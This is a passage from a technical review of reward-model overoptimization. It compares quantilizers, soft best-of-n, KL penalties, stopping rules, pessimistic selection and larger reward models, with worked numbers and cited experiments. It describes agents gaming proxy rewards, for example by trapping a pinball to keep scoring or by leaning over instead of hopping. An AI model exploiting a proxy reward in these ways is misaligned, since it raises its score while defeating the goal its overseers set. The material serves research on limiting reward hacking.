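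Taylor's theorem is therefore a reason to choose a quantilizer over other caps when hidden harm is the main worry and ordinary behaviour is mostly safe. The theorem does not show that capping sacrifices little performance, because it compares only policies that obey the same bound. The loss depends on what a policy outside that bound would have achieved.

### A direct test of quantilizers

Carey also tested quantilizers on two control tasks and a video game, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit. People supplied 901 demonstrations of the first task, 3,835 of the second and 380 of the third. The quantilizers imitated only the top fraction q of the demonstrations, ranked by proxy reward, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

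| Task | Proxy reward | What the proxy maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley to a finish line | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Play video pinball without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring | Somewhat worse |

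The quantilizers beat the proxy maximizer in all three tasks, which agrees with premise 2, that an optimizer without a cap goes past the peak. But in two of the tasks, imitation did better than any of the looser caps. Imitation is the tightest possible cap (q = 1) and involves no optimization at all.

The results also don't follow the theory closely. Pinball was the only task in which the hidden part of the reward could never be positive, so quantilizers should have had their clearest advantage there, but they did best in the hopping task. One likely reason is a shortage of data, since with q = 0.01 a quantilizer has about 38 demonstrations to learn from in the hopping task and about 4 in pinball. Carey notes that the trained agents only approximate true quantilizers, so the guarantees may not apply to them. The experiment is better evidence about imitating small sets of good examples than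 about quantilizing a language model, which can produce as many samples as a developer will pay for.

### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n always picks the highest score, even when it beats the next by a hair. Soft best-of-n makes the choice partly random. It draws n outputs and selects output i with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta r_j}}$$

where rᵢ is the output's proxy reward. With β = 0, this is a single draw from the base policy, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. A developer can therefore adjust the cap smoothly without changing the number of draws.

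Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and prove that the KL divergence is at most

$$\ln\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\beta}}$$

The fraction inside the logarithm also limits how many times likelier any single output can become. With n = 100 and β = 2, that limit is about 7, compared with 100 for ordinary best-of-100.

They also study regret, the gap in true reward between a policy and the best possible one. For ordinary best-of-n, their upper limit on regret depends on the proxy's largest error on any output. For soft best-of-n, it depends on an average of the errors that gives more weight to large ones as β grows. The soft version's limit also has an extra term, which shrinks as β grows and is larger when the base policy rarely gives the best answer. Ordinary best-of-n has the smaller upper limit when the proxy is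 perfect, but under certain conditions soft best-of-n with an intermediate β has the smaller one when the proxy is flawed. A smaller upper limit does not prove that regret itself is smaller, so the theory needs support from experiments.

Aminian and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model answer prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, and another language model judged how harmless the selected replies were. With a weak reward model, harmlessness scores under ordinary best-of-n fell at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. Selecting with the weak reward model changed the score by only a few hundredths, so soft best-of-n did not recover the larger gains available with a strong reward model.

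Another way to soften the choice is to vary n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting n to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. When the proxy scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the resulting policy's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. Its pointwise bound equals the average n. So if the scores have a ceiling, a policy can have both a pointwise bound and a near-optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

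### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The methods above only reweight the base policy's outputs by score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and the resulting divergence from the base policy may have little to do with the reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and that the later decline also took more KL. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

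Some of a model's KL divergence from its starting point can be irrelevant to quality. Suppose a model begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly" and training makes it do so every time. This change alone uses ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of KL, more than best-of-200 does, even if the word makes the answers no better or worse. But as Gao and colleagues point out, a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

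Recent measurements suggest that the inefficiency comes from the training algorithms and not from the aim of maximizing reward under a KL penalty. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 samples per prompt from the base model to estimate the highest average reward that any policy could achieve at each KL divergence. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and replying safely to harmful prompts. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every n they tried, up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt, stayed well below it even after an extensive search for good settings. The researchers measured the same reward they optimized, so the results show how efficiently each method raises the score, but not the point at which true quality falls.

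Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when they plot gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it then peaked at a higher gold reward. Proxy reward may therefore be a better scale for comparing them, though still a rough one. Because of the difference in peaks, a developer who switches from reinforcement learning to best-of-n to stay closer to the base policy may give up some true quality.

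In the gold-model experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy, whatever the strength of the penalty, and a stronger penalty made gold reward level off sooner. The penalty might have been expected to do more, since it pushes the optimizer to find the most reward for each nat of KL divergence from the base policy.

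At the same KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy rewards than policies trained without one. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the two kinds of training therefore produce different policies that merely happen to have the same gold reward. The reader expected the penalty to raise gold reward too if the proxy were accurate enough, since a gain in proxy reward would then also be a gain in gold reward. Someone replied that the extra proxy reward may instead come from exploiting flaws in the proxy, because a run with a strong penalty takes many more steps to reach a given divergence. In that case, the extra proxy reward would disappear once proxies became good enough.

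Gao and colleagues warn that the equivalence between a KL penalty and early stopping could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limits each update, so even the runs with no KL penalty were somewhat restrained. The researchers don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Because they found the equivalence in one setup, a developer who relies on a penalty should check it against fresh measurements of quality.

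A KL budget that works for one method can be badly wrong for another. If best-of-n peaks at 2 nats on some task, a 2-nat limit would probably stop reinforcement learning well before its own peak. Conversely, one of the summarization policies that Stiennon and colleagues recommended had moved 18 nats from its base. Best-of-n would need about 180 million draws per prompt to move that far, so an 18-nat budget would not limit best-of-n in practice. Premise 1 places the peak at "a modest amount of optimization", but how many nats is modest depends on the method.

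## What a cap forgoes and what a wrongly set cap costs

Even for a single method, the same cap can look helpful, slightly harmful or very harmful, depending on what the system would have done without it. It might have optimized the same proxy without limit, stopped at that proxy's peak, or optimized a better proxy.

### Three comparisons for one cap

Suppose gold reward under best-of-n follows the law that Gao and colleagues fitted, d(α − βd), with the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2. Gold reward then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. If a developer caps the system at 12 draws, gold reward rises by 0.94 over the base policy.

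| Alternative to best-of-12 | Gain in gold reward | Cost of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Same proxy, a trillion draws | −0.17 | −1.10 |
| Same proxy, 60,000 draws | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| Same proxy, stopped at its peak (1,400 draws) | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Perfect proxy, 1,400 draws | 3.34 | 2.40 |

The last row assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

The cap helps relative to an optimizer that never stops, but here only an extreme optimizer does worse than the capped system. Every n from 13 to about 3.4 million beats best-of-12, and few developers would draw millions of answers to one prompt. With a weak proxy whose peak came at n = 19, best-of-3 would beat every n above about 300.

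The loss from a cap, measured relative to the peak, can never be negative. This comparison suits a developer who has already chosen a proxy and wants to know how much they would lose by placing the cap badly.

Relative to a perfect proxy, the shortfall is 2.40, nearly twice the largest gain the flawed proxy can offer. Best-of-12 with a perfect proxy would gain 1.63, so 1.71 of the shortfall comes from stopping at 12 draws and 0.69 from the flawed proxy's errors. The cap forgoes a quarter of the available gain with the flawed proxy and about half with the perfect one.

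### How much a misplaced cap loses

The fitted laws give the cost relative to the peak for any cap. Under the best-of-n law, the gain at the peak, d = α/2β, is α²/4β. If a cap stops the system at a fraction f of that distance, the gain is

$$f\,\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha - \frac{f\alpha}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}\,(2f - f^2)$$

The system therefore keeps 2f − f² of the peak gain and loses (1 − f)² of it. Under the reinforcement learning law, d(α − β ln d), the peak gain is β times the peak's distance. A system at a fraction f of that distance keeps f(1 − ln f) of the peak gain. The coefficients cancel in both cases, so the share lost depends only on f.

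| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of gain lost, best-of-n | Share of gain lost, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 56% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 6% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25% | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 39% |
| 3 | 9 | 400% | 130% |

A loss above 100% means the system ends up worse than the base policy. Small errors in setting the cap lose little of the gain because both curves are flat near the top. A developer who allows only a quarter of the ideal KL budget still keeps 75% or 85% of the gain, depending on the curve. The reinforcement learning figures for tight caps are probably too favourable, since that law is unreliable close to the base policy.

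In the invented example, best-of-12 is at half the peak's distance, so it keeps 75% of the gain. Its pointwise bound is 12, compared with 1,400 at the peak, which makes it more than 100 times tighter. Giving up a quarter of the gain for that tighter bound could be a very good trade if the base policy sometimes produces seriously harmful outputs. This is the strongest numerical case for mild optimization that these laws provide.

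If only gold reward matters, setting the cap too high is better here than setting it too low. Drawing 60,000 answers, about 43 times too many, loses 7% of the peak gain, while drawing 35, or 40 times too few, loses 13%. The excess does little harm because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, n. But with a weak proxy, for which gold reward peaks at n = 19, drawing 40 times too many would lose 46%. A developer therefore needs at least a rough idea of where the peak is before deciding which error to risk.

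### Why proxy scores cannot locate the peak

According to Premise 3, a developer can set a cap near the peak without seeing true quality. A small change to the earlier three-answer example shows why this can't hold in general. Suppose the answer labelled as a hack is excellent, with a true acceptability of 1 instead of 0.4, while its probability and proxy reward stay the same. Best-of-n now improves with every extra draw and averages 0.99 at n = 100, instead of 0.47. The proxy scores, KL divergence and selected answers are identical in both versions, so a developer couldn't use them to tell which version is real.

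Any method for placing a cap must therefore use either some measurements of true quality or an assumption about how the proxy fails. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping reinforcement learning jobs on a shared computing platform, and its results suggest that the measurements matter a great deal:

| Stopping rule | Share of stopped jobs that were overoptimizing | Share of overoptimizing jobs it caught | Share of healthy jobs it stopped |
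|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every job at a fixed point | 57% | not reported here | 64.5% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | not reported here | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Use evaluation results | 98.3% | not reported here | 1.5% |

Stopping at a fixed point looked best on speed and compute use, but it cut short about two thirds of the jobs that were improving normally. Watching the training loss did not help much, because the loss levels off at similar points in normal and overoptimizing jobs.

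### Early stopping with a guarantee

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that provably prevents a fall in true reward, provided the developer can say how wrong the proxy might be. They studied reinforcement learning in small artificial worlds, where a policy can be described by a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The proxy and the true reward are therefore directions in the space of such lists, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

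Early in training, the agent's behaviour moves straight in the proxy's direction. Eventually it reaches a limit on what behaviour is possible and has to turn, and each turn may take it in a direction that lowers the true reward. If the true reward is at most 30° from the proxy, an agent moving within 60° of the proxy's direction stays within 90° of the true reward's direction, so the true reward can't fall. In general, the rule stops training when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the maximum possible, where θ is the largest angle the developer considers possible between the proxy and the true reward. For 30°, the threshold is half the maximum.

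Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states, using proxies that blended the true reward with an unrelated one. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With it, true reward never fell, but the agents lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is large because the rule stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward within the allowed angle of the proxy could start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

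The developer needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, but doesn't have to keep measuring true quality during the run. A limit that is too high stops the agent sooner than necessary, while one that is too low can lead to a result as bad as having no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. The rule also requires estimates of how often the agent takes each action in each state, which are noisy and resource-intensive in large environments. Unlike a fixed distance, the stopping point adapts to each run, but the developer still has to choose the angle limit that determines it.

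### Calibrating the cap on measured quality

A more direct approach is to measure true quality on a sample and calculate the best cap from it. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, ranks them by proxy reward and looks for the n at which an extra draw stops helping. For best-of-n, this is where

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

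with Q(u) again the true quality at rank u. When n = 10, the factor 1 + n ln u is positive for the top 9.5% of the ranking and negative for the rest. The condition holds when the weighted quality of the top answers exactly balances that of the others.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a proxy that matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where higher proxy scores meant lower true reward. When this reversal affected the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best setting achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50. They then trained small reward models on a larger model's preferences, with and without random errors in the labels, and applied them to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. The method found the peak in cases where true reward rose and then fell. If a proxy disagreed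 with the true reward from the start, the best setting left the base policy unchanged.

That test used about 10 million answers with known gold rewards, far more than people could rate. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating the cap once, using either a language model as judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The quality of the cap then depends on the quality of that model's ratings.

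A developer who looks for a zero slope and stops at the first decline can also miss a higher peak further on. True reward under best-of-n can have more than one turning point, contrary to Khalaf and colleagues' claim that any bounded true reward gives at most one. Suppose quality is 0.2 in the bottom half of the ranking, 0.9 in the next 45%, 0.1 in almost all of the top 5%, and 1 in the top 0.01%. Best-of-n then averages 0.51 at n = 1, 0.71 at n = 4, 0.11 at n = 100 and nearly 1 at n = 100,000. Few developers could draw enough samples to reach the higher peak in this example. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that the curve has no more turning points than Q does.

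Gui and colleagues also tested a way to guard against a cap that fits noise in the calibration data. They used half of the labelled data to decide whether a task needs a cap and where to put it, and the other half to check whether the cap helps. The check reliably identified the tasks where a cap improved results.

One calibrated setting may not suit every purpose. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (2026) applies soft best-of-n to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers tried four degrees of softness with 75 candidate actions on 60 cases, repeating each ten times. They measured how often the robot completed its task safely and how often it broke a safety constraint. No single setting was best on both measures for every type of scoring error, and softening the choice helped only modestly.

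### Pessimistic selection

Instead of looking for the right n, a developer can change the selection rule so that a large n does less damage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, begin with a limit on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constant factors, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

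Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the base policy's answers. C measures how much more likely the comparison policy's answers are under that policy than under the base policy, so it is large when the base policy rarely gives good answers. With more draws, the first term shrinks because a good answer is more likely to turn up, while the second grows because the highest scores increasingly reflect the reward model's errors. The n that balances the two terms grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3), and both C and ε vary from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues say that in practice it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins, especially for an individual prompt.

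Their alternative drops answers whose scores fall below a threshold and weights each of the others by how far its score exceeds the threshold. This gives the best policy under a penalty on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when an output's probability increases sharply. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to 9.5%, as in the earlier example, produces a KL divergence of only 1 nat but a χ² divergence of about 4,500. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty strength β of 0.1, the penalty would be about 450 for a gain in reward of at most 1.

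The number of draws and the strength of the cap, β, are now separate settings. For a fixed β, true reward is guaranteed to stay above a certain level, however many draws are made. But β is itself a cap, since it limits the increase in any output's probability to a factor of about 1/β. The best β is about ε/√C, so it depends on the same unknown quantities as the best n.

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on GSM8K, using a small Phi-3 model and four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base policy:

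| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection, best β |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented real damage with the weakest reward model and made no clear difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β but fixed n at 8,192. Choosing n well would also have avoided some of the damage.

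Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection rule can fully make up for a poor reward model. For any rule, there are cases in which the shortfall is at least ε√C/4, which is a quarter of the reward scale when ε = 0.1 and C = 100. A developer can reduce this minimum shortfall only with a more accurate reward model or a base policy that gives good answers more often.

Fixed pessimism can pass over better answers when their high scores are deserved. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead adjusts the pessimism for each prompt. It estimates how densely the proxy scores cluster near the maximum and selects more cautiously when they are denser. It outperformed fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests, and it needs no quality labels. However, it relies on the pattern of scores to indicate how far to trust the highest ones. That pattern is not enough in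 the three-answer example, where the two versions have identical scores but require different degrees of caution.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues' method, which they call caution, adjusts the proxy reward of individual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the base policy. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of the error from each answer's proxy reward. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers, but not information about which answers are correct.

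The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K and tested it on all three of their benchmarks. Each cell below gives the peak accuracy, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

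On GSM8K, a developer who managed to place a fixed cap exactly at the reward model's peak would get 79.3%. Caution did better even at n = 512. In effect, the penalty turns the proxy into a better one, so even a cap placed exactly at the old peak can give lower accuracy than the same draws could have achieved with the penalty.

The method reduces the need for a tight cap but does not remove it. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with both scores still fell by 7.5 points. On the two harder benchmarks, the best choice was to ignore the reward model, which a developer could learn only by checking answers. The strength of the penalty matters less, since a wide range of settings worked well on GSM8K. The network's training error is a poor guide to its design. The versions that reproduced the reward model's representation most accurately gave lower final accuracy, because they also reproduced it well for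 unusual answers and so failed to flag them.

The penalty is based on the assumption that unfamiliar answers are more likely to be overrated. That seems reasonable for school mathematics, where correct solutions tend to look alike. It would be less reasonable for tasks where the best answers are unlike anything the base policy usually writes.

### Whether best-of-n is already good enough

Huang and colleagues' theory implies that best-of-n is sometimes the wrong method even with the ideal n. In the worst case, its shortfall in expected reward grows with ε^(2/3), while the shortfall from pessimistic selection is proportional to ε. With ε = 0.01 and everything else equal, the shortfalls are roughly 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.01 for pessimistic selection.

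Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that this gap comes from the choice of measure. The comparisons used in training show which answer is better but not by how much, so they propose judging a policy by its win rate, which is how often its answer beats one from the base policy. On that measure, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any selection rule can be, up to a logarithmic factor. They also construct cases in which pessimistic selection does much worse. These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, whose worst cases depend on rare answers with very high rewards, because such answers can change an average a lot while barely affecting a win rate.

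Which result matters depends on what the developer cares about. A slightly worse answer and a disastrous one count as the same loss in a win rate. That is probably fine for choosing between drafts of an email, but a proof about win rates gives little reassurance about a system that could occasionally do serious damage, because there the size of the loss matters.

Best-of-n still overoptimizes on the win-rate measure when n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose sampling at random from the answers in the top 1/M by proxy reward. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, though they derive it differently than Taylor does. To approximate it with M = 10, a developer can draw 1,000 answers and pick one of the 100 highest-scoring at random. With M fixed, drawing more answers makes the approximation more accurate without making the selection more extreme.

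The developer still has to choose M, and the guarantee for a given M depends on the reward model's accuracy. If a policy makes no answer more than M times as likely as the base policy does, it encounters the reward model's ranking errors at most M times as often. If the reward model misranks a fraction e of ordinary pairs, the resulting loss is therefore guaranteed to be at most about M × e. Win rates cannot differ by more than 1, so if the model misranks one pair in ten, this limit rules nothing out when M is 10 or more. To loosen the cap and keep the same guarantee, a developer needs a reward model that makes proportionally fewer mistakes.

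## How better reward models move the peak

Premise 4 is that the peak stays at modest optimization even as developers train larger reward models on more comparisons. If the peak instead moves to higher optimization, developers lose more performance by keeping a fixed cap.

### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons and fitted their two laws to each. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters, and larger models had a lower β, the coefficient that determines how soon gold reward starts to fall. Under reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size, and the differences between sizes came entirely from the fall in β. They interpret the lower β as a sign that larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar outputs.

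Under the reinforcement learning law, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, so a small fall in β moves it a long way. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats. With β = 0.4, it peaks at 20 nats and is 32% higher. But a developer who left the budget at 7.4 nats would still get 91% of the new peak reward, because the curve is flat near the top. The peak can therefore move a long way even when keeping the old cap loses little reward.

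The trends were roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in size lowered β by about the same amount. They can't continue forever, since β would eventually reach zero. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, so the experiment could not show what happens when the two are the same size.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to gold reward, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

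The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with the same prediction error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. If they are right, a developer could use that error to judge how far to loosen a cap.

### The earlier example with a better reward model

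The invented best-of-n example had α = 1 and β = 0.2, and a cap at 12 draws kept three quarters of the peak gain. Suppose a better reward model halves β and leaves α alone:

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 25 |
| Draws needed to reach the peak | 1,400 | 200 billion |
| Gain at the peak | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Gain with best-of-12 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Share of the peak gain that best-of-12 keeps | 75% | 44% |

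The peak gain doubles, but the capped system improves by only 0.16, so the amount by which it falls short of the peak grows from 0.31 to 1.40.

No developer will draw 200 billion answers to a prompt, so the last row overstates the practical loss. A developer who can draw 1,400 answers would gain 1.88 with the better reward model, and best-of-12 keeps 58% of that. The cap therefore reduces the gain by 0.78, two and a half times as much as with the old reward model. It also blocks most of the improvement from the better reward model, which adds 0.63 at 1,400 draws and a quarter of that at 12.

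### Repeated rounds of feedback

Another way to improve a reward model is to collect fresh comparisons of the optimized policy's own answers, retrain the reward model on them and optimize again. The new reward model has then seen the kind of output that the old one misjudged. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning law. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the rounds add up to

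$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

The last term is the benefit of the fresh feedback, which also moves the peak. With k rounds, the peak is k times as far away and the gain there is k times as large, so four rounds would allow four times the gain at 16 times the KL divergence.

This estimate is very optimistic. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, even though the policy that writes the answers keeps changing, and that distances add up from round to round. The law also fails close to a round's starting point, so a developer can't keep dividing the same distance into ever shorter rounds. In the researchers' interpretation, α reflects the loss from ordinary noise, which fresh feedback doesn't change.

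Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round and gold reward rose. But for most variants the gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, but it limited how far optimization could go. Policies that carried on from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' formula does not account for this problem, because it treats each round as a clean start from wherever the last one ended.

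Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than the alternatives, such as training on the latest round alone or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Each round supplied comparisons for only 1,000 prompts, so part of the benefit may have come simply from having more data. Gao and colleagues' reward models had barely begun to learn at that scale.

### How far data can move the peak

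Aouad and colleagues extended their limit of σ√(2K) on the gain within a KL budget to policies that learn from a finite set of comparisons. Gold rewards are again independent draws from a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The base policy ignores gold reward, so its answers average μ. An optimized policy may use the comparisons in any way it can, as long as its KL divergence from the base policy is at most K. Its average gain Δ then satisfies

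$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The best achievable gain therefore grows with the square root of K or ln M, whichever is smaller. The proof treats the two limits separately.

The limit from K uses a general inequality about changing one probability distribution into another. If the divergence is K, the new average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. Under the base policy R is normal, so the logarithm is t²σ²/2. This gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

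$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The inequality holds for every t, and t = √(2K)/σ makes the right-hand side smallest, at σ√(2K).

The limit from M follows from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than a judge who sees the true gold reward of every compared answer that is relevant to the prompt, picks the best, and takes an average answer if none is better than average. If Z is the judge's gain, then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the relevant compared answers, because the largest of several positive numbers never exceeds their sum. There are at most 2pM such answers on average, so e^(tZ) averages at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). The logarithm of this average is at least t times the average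 of Z. This gives the same inequality as before, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t completes the proof.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to these limits by choosing the comparisons well. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and so rank them all. For example, 100,000 comparisons can rank 447 answers. For large budgets, picking from that ranking gains about σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. A similar result holds when the comparisons contain random errors.

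If 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt and the developer has 100,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 3.90σ. The limit from K reaches the same value at 7.6 nats, or best-of-5,400. With a million comparisons, the data limit rises to 4.45σ, and the two limits meet at 9.9 nats, or best-of-54,000. In this model, a developer with ten times as much data can justify at most about ten times as many draws. Based on the gain that a well-chosen set of comparisons guarantees, the justified increase is only about threefold, because the number of fully ranked answers grows with the square root of the number of comparisons.

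If the developer keeps the cap at 5,400 draws, the extra 900,000 comparisons do not raise the limit on the gain. They could still help a real proxy get closer to that limit, since the model assumes that the policy uses its data as well as possible. But the loss from leaving the cap alone is small here, since 3.90 is 88% of 4.45. On this account, premise 4 is false because the best cap keeps loosening as data accumulate, but the loss from a fixed cap grows slowly.

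The theorem covers where gains in gold reward run out, but not whether gold reward later falls. The proof that the limits are nearly attainable uses a proxy that is the best estimate of gold reward the comparisons allow. Optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers gold reward on average, so a developer who exceeded ln(pM) with that proxy would waste effort but do no damage. Aouad and colleagues advise matching K to ln(pM) because going further risks overoptimization. That advice also depends on the observation that real proxies are worse than this best estimate.

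### Testing the data limit

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

The peak gain closely followed a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M), with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99 across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method. For the smallest proxy without label noise, R² was 0.99, compared with 0.80 for growth with √M and 0.57 for growth in proportion to M. The formula still fitted well when random errors reversed a third of the labels.

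The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M), and slightly better with noisy labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so even a very good fit to one is little evidence against the other. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better when the labels had no errors.

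A more important limitation for setting caps is that the fits describe the height of the peak but not the n at which it occurs. The tenfold rule comes from the theory alone. The researchers did not train a policy. Their second selection method reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so it could only produce answers the base policy had already written. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so greater prompt variety may have contributed to the gains.

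Sriraman and Block reach a similar conclusion from the reward model's error rate. One term in their upper bound on the loss in win rate grows with n times e, where e is the share of pairs that the reward model misranks. Another term shrinks as n grows, because more draws make good answers easier to find. In one version of the bound, this second term is proportional to 1/n, so the best n grows as 1/√e, apart from a logarithmic factor. Cutting the error rate to a quarter would then justify about twice as many draws.

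### Ensembles of reward models

Before much stronger reward models were available, researchers tried to improve results by combining several weak ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds. An answer that exploits a flaw in one proxy may not get an inflated score from the other four. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

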